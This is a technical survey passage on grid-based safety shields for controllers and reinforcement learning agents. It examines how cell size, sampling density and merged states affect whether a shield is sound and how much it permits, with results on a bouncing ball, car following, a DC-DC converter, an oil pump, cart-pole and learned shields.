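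Cells of side 1 give a grid of 16. If the obstacle fits within the four central cells, the computation discards those four and marks the other 12. A state at (1.05, 0.5) is 1.16 from the center, too far out to hit the obstacle. After one period it is at about (0.85, −0.80), the same distance from the center but inside one of the discarded cells. Its starting cell has only one action, so that cell loses its mark. All eight cells along the sides lose their marks this way in the first round. The second round removes the four corner cells because they lead to side cells, and the shield is then empty.

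An argument about area shows that no grid, however fine, can work for cells that come within 2 units of the center. This limits a remark by Brorholt and colleagues that finer grids could still work because safety matters only at the end of each period.

Suppose some of those cells survive, and let W be the part of the safe region inside the circle of radius 2. The only action is the turn, which keeps states inside that circle and must lead from surviving cells to surviving cells, so it maps W into itself. The turn also preserves area, so the turned copy of W must fill W, except perhaps for a set with no area. But inside the circle, the edges of W are horizontal and vertical, while those of the turned copy are tilted by 69 degrees. The two shapes can match only if W has no edges inside the circle, which means W is either the whole disk or empty. It can't be the whole disk, because the disk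 contains the obstacle, so W is empty, which contradicts the assumption that some of those cells survive.

The argument holds for any rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. It applies to exact transitions and to over-approximations, but a model built from samples could miss the fatal transitions and produce a nonempty but unsound shield. Li and Liu also give pure rotation as an example of a system with zero margin, for which their algorithm returns an empty set. The zero margin also follows from area, because rotation preserves area and landing strictly inside K from every point in K would require shrinking K.

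A grid can still work for such systems if its cells follow the motion. If the grid divides angle and distance from the center instead of x and y, the system stays in the same distance cell as it moves, and the loss disappears.

Control actions can also supply the missing margin, though sometimes not enough of it. Brorholt and colleagues extended the oscillator into a model of a satellite that can also move inward or outward by 1% of its distance from the center at each step. On a rectangular grid of 176,400 cells, the shield was not empty, but it still excluded a large area around the central obstacle where going straight ahead or moving outward would have been safe. This is probably because a satellite near the center can move outward only slightly at each step. A square grid with that many cells has 420 on each side, each about 0.01 wide. A satellite half a unit from the center moves outward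 by only 0.005, half the width of a cell.

### What a shield converges to as the cells shrink

On the platform, the loss approaches zero as the cells shrink. Suppose the grid starts at 0 and has cells of width w, where w is at most 1 meter. The last whole cell ends less than w before the end of the platform, and the first cell edge at or after the 1-meter mark is less than w beyond it. The shield allows moving left everywhere between these two points, so it loses less than 2w of the stretch where moving left is safe. The same reasoning gives a loss of less than 2w for moving right, so the total loss is below 4w out of 6 meters. With cells 0.03 meters wide, the actual loss is 0.06 meters, or 1% of the safe total.

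For systems in general, the margin argument shows which actions the shield permits again as the cells shrink. Suppose the cells are small enough for the argument to apply to a set K with a positive margin. An action that takes the current state a distance e′ inside K becomes available once the cells are no larger than e′/(L + 1) and the current cell lies wholly inside K. At 1.2 meters on the platform, moving left lands 0.2 meters inside the edge, so the shield is certain to allow it when the cells are at most 0.1 meters wide. At exactly 1 meter, moving left lands on the edge, and the shield blocks it however narrow the cells are, unless a cell boundary falls exactly at 1 meter.

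Convergence theorems for grids are older than shields and come from viability theory. In that theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can stay within given limits forever, which corresponds to the true safe region. *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1993) proved that kernels computed on suitable finite sets of points converge to the true kernel. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) restates a later version by Saint-Pierre, in which the computed kernel converges as the grid spacing goes to zero.

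These results need no margin, but they do not give a sound shield on any particular grid. A system that starts at one grid point rarely lands exactly on another, so the classical algorithm enlarges the set of possible landing points until it contains a grid point. The controller may then choose any grid point in the enlarged set. The rounding error therefore favors the controller, whereas in a shield's safety game it favors the opponent. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that the classical kernel on a finite grid can count unsafe states as safe.

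Liniger and Lygeros instead treated the rounding error as a disturbance that the opponent chooses and the controller must withstand. The resulting kernel lies inside the true one and guarantees a safe control for every state in the cell around each grid point, not just for the point itself. In simulations and experiments with miniature race cars, the more cautious kernel led to safer driving and slightly slower laps.

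Li and Liu prove that both outer and inner approximations of the safe region converge for the same class of systems, but only the inner result requires a margin. The outer approximations contain the true safe region and shrink to it as the boxes get smaller. They can't serve as shields because they may include states from which safety is impossible. The inner approximations can serve as shields, but Li and Liu prove only that they contain every set with a large enough margin. For the oscillator, the outer approximations converge to the true region while the inner ones stay empty.

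Li and Liu prove that the true safe region, meaning the largest one, has zero margin whenever it is smaller than the set of states the designer calls safe. If every state in the region could land strictly inside it, then states just outside could too, and the region would not be the largest. The platform is an exception because its safe region is the whole safe set. In most control problems, some states the designer calls safe lead to failure whatever the controller does, like those of a boat close to the waterfall. In these problems, a fine grid can approach the true region from inside but is not guaranteed to cover all of it.

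In practice, the inner approximation can come close to the true region. Li and Liu computed inner and outer approximations for a nonlinear system with two variables and no control. With boxes as small as 0.03, the inner approximation covered 94.9% of the area of their finest outer approximation. Coverage rose to 96.9% at 0.01 and 97.9% at 0.004. The true region lies between the inner and outer approximations, so at 0.004 the part of it that the inner approximation missed was at most 2.1% of the outer area.

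Liu's theorem uses the margin to give a decision procedure. It assumes that the dynamics stretch distances by a bounded factor and that the states and actions come from closed, bounded sets. For any two disturbance levels δ₁ < δ₂, however close, a fine enough grid either yields a controller that meets the specification under disturbances up to δ₁ or proves that no controller can meet it under disturbances up to δ₂. An empty shield on such a grid therefore means that no controller can keep the system safe under disturbances up to δ₂, although the undisturbed system may still be safe, as the oscillator shows. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves a counterpart for systems with random transitions, where suitable finite abstractions exist under a mild assumption.

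A method by Tabbara and colleagues can help show whether a particular blocked state is truly unsafe or blocked only because the grid is too coarse. It assigns each state a value that is positive if the state is good, meaning that the system can safely reach its target from there or, in the pure safety case, avoid failure. For every cell, the method computes a lower bound on this value and, if the set of controls is finite, an upper bound. A positive lower bound proves that all states in the cell are good, and a negative upper bound proves that all of them are bad. Cells with neither proof are undecided, and these are the only ones where a finer grid could change the result. The bounds hold at any resolution. For tasks that combine reaching a target with avoiding failure, and that discount later outcomes, they also prove that the bounds converge to the true value on uniform grids under certain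 conditions.

### What refinement costs

Halving the cell width in k dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2 to the power k, and the shields that Brorholt and colleagues computed in 2023 closely follow this rule. In the car-following problem, reducing the granularity from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of cells from 190,000 to 1.5 million, a factor of about 8, as expected for three dimensions. For the oil pump, reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the number of cells from 280,000 to 1.1 million, a factor of about 4. The oil pump has more variables than the other problems, so the smaller factor suggests that the designers refined only two of them.

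If the loss of permissiveness is proportional to the cell width, as it roughly is on the platform, then cutting it to a tenth in k dimensions requires 10^k times as many cells, or a million times as many in six dimensions. *Approximating Backstop Viability Kernels* describes the same trade-off for a special type of viability kernel on a regular grid with n points along each of d dimensions, or n^d points in total. Under certain conditions, a simple nearest-neighbor method has an error proportional to 1/n. A more elaborate representation of the set reduces the error to the order of 1/n², so the same accuracy takes far fewer points.

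The number of transitions can grow even faster than the number of cells. Liu planned a route around obstacles for a vehicle whose state has two dimensions for position and one for heading. With a cell width of 0.2 and no disturbance, the model had 12,880 states and about 3 million transitions, and took 16 seconds to compute. With a cell width of 0.05 and a disturbance of 0.05, it had 782,691 states and 1.7 billion transitions, and took 77 minutes. Quartering the width in three dimensions should multiply the states by 64, and the actual factor was 61. The transitions grew by a factor of about 570, partly because the disturbance means each move can end in more of the small cells.

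Splitting only the cells that need it keeps their number down in favorable cases, but Li and Liu note that their bisection method may split every cell in the worst case. This produces (s/ε + 1)^n cells, where s is the width of the safe set, ε is the smallest cell width and n is the number of dimensions. Another option is to leave variables out. Liniger and Lygeros computed the kernel for their race cars using four state variables instead of the full model's six, by assuming that the car moves at constant velocity within each segment of its path and can switch instantly to the velocity of the next.

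## Experiments that vary the resolution of the grid

Designers rarely know a system's margin for error, so they usually choose a grid by trial and error. They pick a cell size, compute the shield and check whether it allows anything useful. In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues recorded this process for four control problems, at two or three resolutions each.

### The control problems

The four include the bouncing ball and the car-following problem, in which the agent should stay as close as possible to the car in front without hitting it. Either car can speed up, slow down or keep its speed at any time, and both can reverse. If the agent's car is standing still and the other car is close or backing up fast, the shield forces the agent to reverse.

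The DC-DC converter is a circuit that turns 10 volts into 15 by alternately storing energy in a coil and releasing it. The output must stay within half a volt of 15, and the agent should switch as rarely as possible. The oil pump fills a tank, and a machine draws oil from it in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with some random variation. The volume must stay between two limits, and the agent should keep it low to reduce wear. The pump must stay off for two seconds after the agent turns it off.

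The paper also includes a fifth problem, the random walk, in which a player must cover a distance of 1 in less than 1 unit of time. The paper's synthesis tables omit it, but the lead author examined it at four resolutions in an earlier thesis.

### Finding transitions by simulation

For each cell and action, the sampling method runs simulations from n evenly spaced points per dimension, or n^k points in k dimensions. Each simulation lasts one control period. If the outcome is partly random, the designer either samples the random quantity as an extra dimension or uses its worst value. For the ball, this is the greatest possible loss of speed at a bounce.

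The number of simulations grows quickly. The grid for the car-following problem has 1.5 million cells. Simulating three actions from 64 points in each cell, four along each of three dimensions, takes nearly 300 million simulations, before counting the choices of the car in front.

To see how many transitions this method misses, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the bouncing ball, simulated one random action from each, and checked whether the list already contained the resulting transition. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, the list contained it more than 99% of the time. Adding points improved accuracy more than shrinking the cells did. But this test weights each transition only by how often random states produce it, and a single rare transition can decide whether an action is safe.

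They therefore also tested each finished shield for a million episodes with an agent that chose actions at random. They preferred a random agent because a trained one might have learned to behave safely and so would test the shield less. For the last three problems in the table below, a test with no violations gives 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe, which allows for up to about five unsafe runs in a million.

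### Results for four problems

In the table, "start rejected" means the initial state lies outside the safe region, so the shield allows no action there, though it may still allow actions in other states.

| Problem | Granularity | Cells | Points per dimension | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 | 1m 50s | Unsafe run found |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 4, 8, 16 | 2m 14s, 4m 02s, 11m 03s | No violation found |
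| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16m 49s, 19m 00s, 27m 21s, 56m 32s | No violation found |
| Car following | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 1m 50s | Start rejected |
| Car following | 0.5 | 1.5 million | up to 4 | 13m 16s, 23m 03s, 35m 55s | No violation found |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41s | No violation found |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3, 4 | 1m 50s, 3m 30s | Start rejected |
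| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2, 3, 4 | 3m 43s, 8m 59s, 18m 11s | No violation found |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 2, 3, 4 | 15m 48s, 38m 26s, 1h 19m | No violation found |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3m 07s | Start rejected |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2, 3, 4 | 32m 15s, 1h 37m, 5h 23m | No violation found |

For car following and the oil pump, halving the cell width turned a shield that was useless from the initial state into one that worked.

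These rejections are firmer evidence than the acceptances. Every transition found by simulation belongs in the grid model, because some state in the cell makes that move. Simulation can miss transitions, but adding the missing ones can only remove actions that the shield permits. If the shield rejects the initial state on an incomplete list of transitions, it would also reject it on the complete list, whereas the missing transitions might overturn an acceptance. Two points per dimension are therefore enough to show that a granularity of 1 is too coarse for the cars and 0.2 too coarse for the pump, provided that the simulations are accurate.

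The table shows only that the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1 for the cars and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the pump, at least for grids placed like these. Cell widths are not comparable across problems, because each problem has its own units. The converter's voltage, for example, has to stay within a band 1 volt wide, and a cell width of 0.05 divides that band into only 20 cells.

The results also do not show how permissive the accepted shields are. The converter's shields at granularities of 0.02 and 0.01 both pass the test, and the finer one needs four times as many cells, but the paper does not report how many more actions it allows. The learning experiments used only one granularity per problem, so they cannot be used to compare permissiveness across granularities either.

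### How sparse sampling can hide a coarse grid

For the converter at a grid size of 0.05, the shield accepts the initial state with two points per dimension, and no violation occurs in a million episodes, but with three or four points the shield rejects that state. The three runs use the same grid and differ only in their lists of transitions. The rejections are the reliable results, so 0.05 is too coarse for this problem. The run with two points missed the transitions that would have shown this.

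The robot that always steps exactly 1 meter left or right on the 4-meter platform shows how an unsound shield can pass its tests. With 0.9-meter cells whose edges are at 0.65, 1.55, 2.45 and 3.35, the correct shield is empty. But if the designer simulates only from the center of each cell, the computation keeps all three cells and allows both moves in the middle one. This happens because a step either way from the center of the middle cell, at 2 meters, lands in a neighboring cell, and a step inward from the center of either neighbor lands back in the middle cell.

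A robot that starts at 2 meters visits only 1, 2 and 3 meters, and this shield keeps it on the platform forever, so no number of test runs from there would reveal a fault. But a robot that starts at 1.6 meters may step left to 0.6, which lies in a discarded cell where the shield permits no action. If the designer also simulates from the edges of each cell, the list includes this transition and the shield is empty again.

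The converter's two-point shield may be safe in the same accidental way. The transitions it lacks may start from states that no run under the shield reaches, or they may matter only as part of chains that no real run can follow. Brorholt and colleagues make a related point, that sampled shields do so well in tests because a model defined over whole cells is already conservative and so often tolerates small errors in its transitions. The shield may also permit violations, but too rarely for a million random episodes to show one, and the tests cannot distinguish these cases.

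At a granularity of 0.02, the converter's shield accepts the initial state whether two, three or four points are used. This suggests that the system can be controlled safely from that state and that the coarse grid caused the rejection at 0.05. The finer grid with two points took 3 minutes 43 seconds, about as long as the coarser one with four.

For the bouncing ball at a granularity of 0.02, by contrast, the two-point shield allowed a run in which the ball died, so sparse sampling had missed some transitions that real runs follow. Adding points removed the dangerous actions and kept the initial state in the safe region. The grid therefore seems to have been fine enough, although the reachability tool JuliaReach could not find a shield at this granularity, perhaps because its estimates are too cautious.

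The distance between sample points helps explain why two points were enough for the ball at a granularity γ of 0.01. If the n points include the edges of the cell, they lie γ/(n − 1) apart. Two points are then 0.02 apart on the coarser grid and 0.01 apart on the finer one, while four points on the coarser grid are less than 0.007 apart. Refining the grid also makes the sampling denser, so an experiment that changes only γ mixes the two effects.

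One way to separate the effect of the grid from that of the number of points per cell is to keep the grid fixed and add points until the shield stops changing. The earlier thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) did this for the ball on a 0.02 grid, using 16 and then 256 points per cell. The allowed actions differed in only 88 of 520,000 cells, and the shield with more points was stricter. Such stability is good evidence that the remaining restrictions come from the grid, though not proof. The same check on the converter's 0.05 grid would have revealed the problem immediately.

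### A sweep over the random walk

The thesis also comes closest to a full resolution sweep. Brorholt computed shields for the random walk at granularities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005. The moves are simple enough that Brorholt could calculate where a whole cell can lead without sampling. The shield became visibly more permissive as the cells shrank, and 0.02 was the coarsest granularity at which it allowed any action in the initial state.

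The game's arithmetic explains this threshold. A fast step covers 0.17 and takes 0.05 units of time, and a slow step covers 0.10 and takes 0.12. Each value can be off by up to 0.04 in either direction, so at worst a fast step covers 0.13 and takes 0.09. Eight fast steps cover at least 1.04 in at most 0.72 units of time, so in the true system the start is safe, well within the time limit.

Before every step, the opponent can place the player at the back of the current grid cell and at the end of its time interval. With cells of 0.1, a worst-case fast step therefore advances the player by only one cell in both distance and time, or 0.1 in each. With cells of 0.05, it advances the player by two cells in both, which is again 0.1 in each. On both grids the player gains distance no faster than it uses up time, so a player who starts at zero cannot be sure of finishing. With cells of 0.02, the step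 counts as six cells of distance and five of time, or 0.12 in distance and 0.10 in time, so nine steps reach the finish with time left.

Brorholt published the shields as pictures and did not give the share of safe actions they allow, but it can be calculated with the same arithmetic. The last two columns below cover all states before the finishing line and the time limit. A player who reaches the line counts as finished. The rows for 0.2 and 0.025 are added calculations for grids not tested in the thesis.

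| Granularity | Cells in the grid | Action allowed at the start? | Share of the true safe region kept | Share of safe choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | No | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 144 | No | 74% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 576 | No | 74% | 70% |
| 0.025 | 2,304 | Yes | 91% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 3,600 | Yes | 88% | 87% |
| 0.005 | 57,600 | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The shield is empty at a grid size of 0.2 because a fast step may cover only 0.13, which can leave the player in the same cell. The model therefore includes runs in which the player keeps stepping forward but never leaves that cell.

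At a grid resolution of 0.1, the shield already allows two thirds of all safe choices, but only in states closer to the finish with enough time left, so none of them helps a player at the start. Checking only the initial state would therefore not distinguish this shield from one that allows nothing. It would also not distinguish the shields at 0.025 and 0.005, which both pass the check although the first blocks an eighth of the safe choices.

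The gains from a finer grid are also uneven. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of cells but leaves the safe region unchanged and adds only a few places where the player may step slowly. Going from 0.025 to 0.02 makes the shield slightly worse, because a worst-case fast step of 0.13 is rounded down to 0.125 on the 0.025 grid but to 0.12 on the 0.02 grid.

The curve reaches exactly 100% because every worst-case step length is a multiple of 0.005. The step lengths are also all multiples of 0.01, so a grid of 14,400 cells would have reached 100% too. In most systems the step lengths don't fit a grid exactly, so the curves would only approach 100%.

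The random walk is also an easy case because time only moves forward and a game lasts about ten steps, so the opponent has few chances to exploit the model's imprecision about where the player is within a cell. The ball has to keep bouncing indefinitely and the cars must never collide, so in those problems the error can build up over any number of steps. This may make the change from a usable shield to an empty one much more abrupt.

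### The pole on a cart

A sharp change of this kind appears in the cart-pole problem, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to balance a pole on it. The pole must stay within 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees, of upright. The shield needs only two of the four state variables, the pole's angle and the speed at which it turns. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues got an empty shield from a grid of 20 by 20 cells but a substantial safe region from one of 30 by 30. The shield for the larger grid, which has only 900 cells, took about half a second to compute.

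The paper does not report the sizes in between. Its grid sizes were chosen by visual inspection to make shields from different methods look similar, not by searching for the smallest grid that works. Since a 30-by-30 grid does not come from splitting the cells of a 20-by-20 grid, the result also does not imply that every grid finer than 30 by 30 would work. With exact transitions, a 60-by-60 grid over the same range would allow at least as much as the 30-by-30 grid, but a 40-by-40 grid might not. At half a second per shield, a full curve for this problem would take a few minutes to compute.

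### Grid size in UPPAAL COSHY

In their 2025 paper on UPPAAL COSHY, the tool that automates grid-based shielding, Brorholt and colleagues note that a coarser grid for the bouncing ball gives a less permissive shield, or even one in which no action counts as safe. They do not say at what cell size each of these happens. Their own grid divides velocities from −13 to 13 into 1,300 intervals and heights from 0 to 11 into 550, so each cell is 0.02 wide in both directions.

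That grid has 1.43 million cells, compared with 900,000 in the 2023 paper and 520,000 in the thesis for the same granularity. A raw cell count is a poor guide to how fine a grid is, because the papers cover different ranges of height and velocity, and the tool also keeps a second copy of every cell for a ball that has stopped. All the cells in this second copy are unsafe from the start.

The tool makes it easy to try different resolutions, because the user only types a range and a number of cells for each variable. However, it can miss dangers in more ways than the 2023 method. It checks only sample points to decide whether a cell lies wholly inside the safe set, although this check is exact for the ball. If an action has a random outcome, the tool draws that outcome a chosen number of times instead of covering its range systematically. It can therefore miss rare outcomes, which may make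 a shield look more permissive than the grid justifies.

In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues used the tool to obtain a shield for the converter with 136,800 cells, using three points per dimension and 20 random draws from each point. They observed no unsafe run in 10,000 trials. In 2023, the initial state was rejected on a grid with more than twice as many cells, also with three points per dimension. The new grid may be better proportioned, since the tool allows a different cell width for each variable. The random draws may also have missed transitions that the earlier method found. The 2025 results cover only one grid per problem, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

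After a shield is computed, a companion algorithm called CAAP merges neighboring cells with the same allowed actions into larger boxes, without changing what the shield permits. It reduced the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 boxes, the converter's 136,800 to 571, and the random walk's 40,000 to 60. The final shield therefore needs fine detail mainly along the boundaries where the allowed actions change, but CAAP finds those boundaries only after the shield has been computed on the fine grid.

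### Measuring the loss by volume

Symbolic control, which computes controllers from finite abstractions, has a way to bound the loss caused by a grid without knowing the true safe region. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) solves the same abstract game twice. In the first solution, the opponent resolves every uncertainty against the controller, which gives a region where success is certain. In the second, the controller also makes the opponent's choices, which gives a larger region containing every state from which success is possible. The volume of the gap between the two regions is an upper limit on the volume lost because of the grid, as with Li and Liu's inner and outer approximations.

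If the gap shrinks on finer grids, the shield is approaching the true region, and once the gap is small, further refinement can add little to the shield. Li and Liu's coverage figures for different box sizes form a short curve of this kind, but their system had no control actions, so the curve doesn't measure how much choice an agent would keep.

Volume does not generally measure that loss. For example, with 2-meter cells on the robot's platform, the gap is zero even though the shield blocks the only step into the goal.

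The resolution of the actions also affects what a shield permits. A controller for a continuous input, such as a steering speed, usually considers only a finite selection of values. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* notes that a finer selection enlarges the region where the controller can succeed, but also makes the abstraction larger. If a shield comes out empty, the cause may therefore be too few actions, and shrinking the cells alone might not be the most efficient fix.

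Corsi and colleagues worked on a somewhat larger problem, computing shields on three grids for a mobile robot with two position variables and a heading. They could have used these shields to plot a permissiveness curve. The coarsest grid had cells of 0.10 by 0.10 by 0.30 and the finest 0.06 by 0.06 by 0.20, and all three used the same selection of speeds and steering rates. The computation before deployment took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 on the finest.

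Corsi and colleagues reported only computing times for the three grids, on the grounds that their method guarantees safety and permissiveness by construction. But the guarantee of permissiveness applies to each grid separately, so the three resulting shields may allow quite different amounts of movement. They mention that the robot sometimes got stuck in their simulations. A count for each grid would have shown whether this happened more often with larger cells.

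Other designs make an overly coarse grid harder to notice. The method in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) removes actions whose probability of a violation exceeds a limit, but it always leaves each state its safest action. The shield is therefore never empty, and a designer has to check the computed probabilities to find out which states are safe. The paper notes that the resolution affects which safe policies remain, and that the computation needed for refinement grows steeply. This growth is probably why the published comparisons involve only a few variables.

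## Merged states: what is lost when the model drops a distinction

Suppose a robot comes to a fork with a pit on the left in one state and on the right in another. In each state, the only safe action is to turn away from the pit. If the model merges the two states, either turn may lead into the pit, so the merged state has no safe action and the shield has to discard it.

A grid cell merges states that are close together. A model can also merge states that are far apart, for example by leaving out a variable or treating two different histories as equivalent. Making the cells smaller cannot separate these states.

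Merging more states never adds an allowed action. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves a version of this for agents that cannot observe the full state. If an agent can succeed from a set of states it cannot tell apart, it can also succeed from any subset, because the subset can lead only to states that the full set can also lead to.

### When merging costs nothing

Merging is harmless if the merged states behave alike. Write s ~ t if the model merges states s and t, and call each group of merged states a class. The relation ~ is a bisimulation if s ~ t implies two things:

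- s and t are both safe or both unsafe;
- for every action a and every class D, s can reach D under a exactly when t can.

A shield computed on the merged model then allows the same actions as one computed on the original. Comparing the two computations round by round shows why. At the start, the members of a class are either all marked or all unmarked, and the class is marked exactly when they are. If this holds at the start of a round, an action that may lead from a class to an unmarked class may also lead from every member of the class to an unmarked state. A class and its members therefore lose their marks in the same round and end up with the same allowed actions.

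A shield that guarantees absolute safety depends only on which transitions are possible. If the shield tolerates some risk, merged states must also have the same probability of reaching each class.

On the 4-meter platform, the grid with 1-meter cells is a bisimulation because each step moves a whole cell exactly onto another cell or off the platform, so four cells are enough for a perfect shield.

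Merging states that are not bisimilar does not always make the shield more restrictive. On the river, the 1-kilometer grid puts boats at 2.2 and 2.8 kilometers in the same cell, although rowing keeps only the boat at 2.2 kilometers there. The shield loses nothing by merging them, because both boats will go over the falls whatever they do.

States that agree only approximately can also be merged with a limited loss of permissiveness. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) considers a model whose outputs can stay within a distance ε of the real system's. To keep the real system safe, the designer computes the controller for a safe set shrunk by ε. This controller permits at least as much as the most permissive controller for the real system would if the safe set were shrunk by 2ε.

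### A ball that may be rising or falling

In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues tried describing the bouncing ball by its mechanical energy,

E = mgp + ½mv²,

where m is the ball's mass, g is gravity, p is its height and v its velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball is in free fall, which makes it a convenient axis for a grid. But energy alone is not enough, because a ball that is high enough to hit can have the same energy as one that is too low.

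The model therefore needed a second variable besides energy. Using energy and velocity gave a usable shield, but with energy and height, the computation marked every cell unsafe. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not its direction, so each point in the energy-height space stands for both a rising ball and a falling one.

Brorholt and colleagues attribute the failure to this missing sign. Without the sign, the opponent in the safety game can choose before each step whether the ball is rising or falling. When a ball near the ground bounces and starts to rise, the opponent can turn it around so that it bounces again and loses more energy. The ball never gets back up to 4 meters, where the player could hit it, and eventually it stops bouncing. Hitting a ball that is still high doesn't help, because the hit pushes it down toward the ground, where the opponent can do the same thing.

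A finer grid would not help, because the rising and falling balls are at the same point and so share a cell however small the cells are. Energy and velocity avoid the problem because together they determine the height.

The empty shield is still sound. The soundness theorem in the 2024 paper covers transformations that merge states, because the paper's method computes transitions from every real state that a point could represent.

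### Restoring a distinction with memory

A player who sees only the ball's height could usually work out its direction by remembering the previous height. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that use memory in this way. In its example, a robot moves toward a wall with two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot gets only one altitude reading, from a beacon, and never finds out whether that reading is exactly 1 too high or exactly 1 too low.

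No strategy without memory can guarantee that the robot gets through a door. But the robot can remember the reading and adjust it for its later movements. If the adjusted value is w, the true altitude is either w − 1 or w + 1. The robot moves until w is between 1 and 2, so that both possible altitudes are inside doors.

A coarser summary would record only that the altitude lies somewhere between w − 1 and w + 1. This is a sound over-approximation, but it also includes altitudes between the doors, where the robot would hit the wall. The proof of safety then fails, although the robot's movements are the same. Pan and colleagues' tool looks for a summary that keeps the distinctions safety depends on. It solved 29 of 30 test problems, either by finding a safe strategy or by proving that none exists.

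Shields can also use memory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) bases its shields on the set of states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. Updating this set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

### Leaving out a variable

Designers often leave variables out of a shield's model to keep it small. This can make the shield too strict or unsafe, depending on the model's assumptions about the missing values.

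UPPAAL COSHY needs a value for every variable to run its simulations, so it sets each omitted variable to its initial value. Brorholt and colleagues (2025) warn that this can make the shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is that a variable can be omitted if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only tracks performance. For the bouncing ball, they omit a clock that is always zero when the player chooses and a counter that records the cost of hits.

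Omitting other variables can make the shield unsafe, as the river example shows. Suppose the river is either calm or in flood for a whole trip, and a drifting boat moves 1 kilometer per step in calm water and 2 kilometers in a flood. Rowing still holds the boat in place before the 2-kilometer mark. If the designer omits the flood and assumes a calm river, the shield on the 1-kilometer grid still lets a boat at half a kilometer drift. In a flood, that boat drifts to 2.5 kilometers and can no longer avoid the falls.

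The sound alternative lets the opponent choose the missing value. Drifting from the first kilometer may then lead to the strong current, so the shield blocks drifting even on calm days. The boat may only row, which removes a third of its safe choices on a calm day.

*AbsSynthe* (2014) solves large safety games by merging states into classes. The merging is sound, meaning that a controller that wins the smaller game also wins the original. An algorithm described in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) starts with only the variables in the safety condition and sorts the resulting states into winning, losing and unknown. It then adds variables that separate winning states from unknown ones, until it can classify the initial states as winning or losing.

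### Models learned by merging histories

In the merges so far, the designer knows the system. Without a model of the environment, a program can build one from the agent's experience, but it then has to guess which situations are the same.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, rebuild the shield repeatedly during training from a model of this kind. They use a variant of RPNI, an established algorithm that works as follows:

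1. It arranges all recorded episodes in a tree, with one state for each sequence of moves seen so far. The moves include observable choices by the environment, such as how much water flows into a tank.
2. It keeps the root as the first state of the model and goes through the others, shortest history first.
3. It merges each state into one already kept, unless the merge would make the same moves produce two different outcomes. Merging two states also forces it to merge the states that the same moves lead to.
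4. If a state conflicts with every state kept so far, it becomes a new state of the model.

von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe RPNI as greedy because it accepts possible merges without scoring them. With little data there are few conflicts, so it merges too much.

Suppose the robot on the platform starts at half a meter. In one episode it steps left and falls, and in another it steps right and stays on. The tree has no conflicts, so RPNI merges all its states into one, in which left always fails and right never does. At 1.5 meters, the resulting shield blocks a safe step left. At 3.5 meters, it allows only a step right, which takes the robot off the platform.

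A run in which the robot steps right until it falls is inconsistent with the merge. With that run in the data, RPNI keeps four states, one for each position on the way. The robot had to fall once before the model was corrected, whereas an over-approximation would have prevented the fall.

### How Waga and colleagues limit merging

Waga and colleagues changed RPNI to merge two states only if the data contain the same sequence of moves and outcomes from both, and that sequence is longer than a threshold called MinDepth. In the platform example, this would have prevented the merge, because neither episode continued after its first step.

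They set the threshold to

MinDepth = min( ⌈M − ℓ⌉ / ℓ, 5 ),

where M is the maximum length of an episode, ℓ is the average length so far, and ⌈…⌉ means rounding up. If episodes can last 100 steps and average 20, the threshold is 4. Once the average reaches 50, it falls to 1, and merging becomes easier. The number of episodes does not appear in this formula, so collecting more data does not relax the threshold unless episodes also get longer. Waga and colleagues leave further study of it to future work.

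They also changed how the shield handles actions with no recorded outcome. The standard construction would block them, which would stop the agent from exploring. Their version treats an untried action as leading to a safe state, so gaps in the data make the shield more permissive and less safe.

They compared this method with unshielded learning and with "safe padding," an earlier method that learns a model without merging observations. The table gives averages over 30 training runs, using the reward of the best controller from each run.

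| Problem | Undesired episodes, no shield | Undesired episodes, safe padding | Undesired episodes, learned shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 918.9 | 921.8 |
| Two robots on a grid | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | −69.1 | −65.9 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | −147.6 | −92.9 |
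| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Sidewalk robot | 374 | 428 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Car racing | 180 | 141 | 42 | 375.5 | 622.1 |

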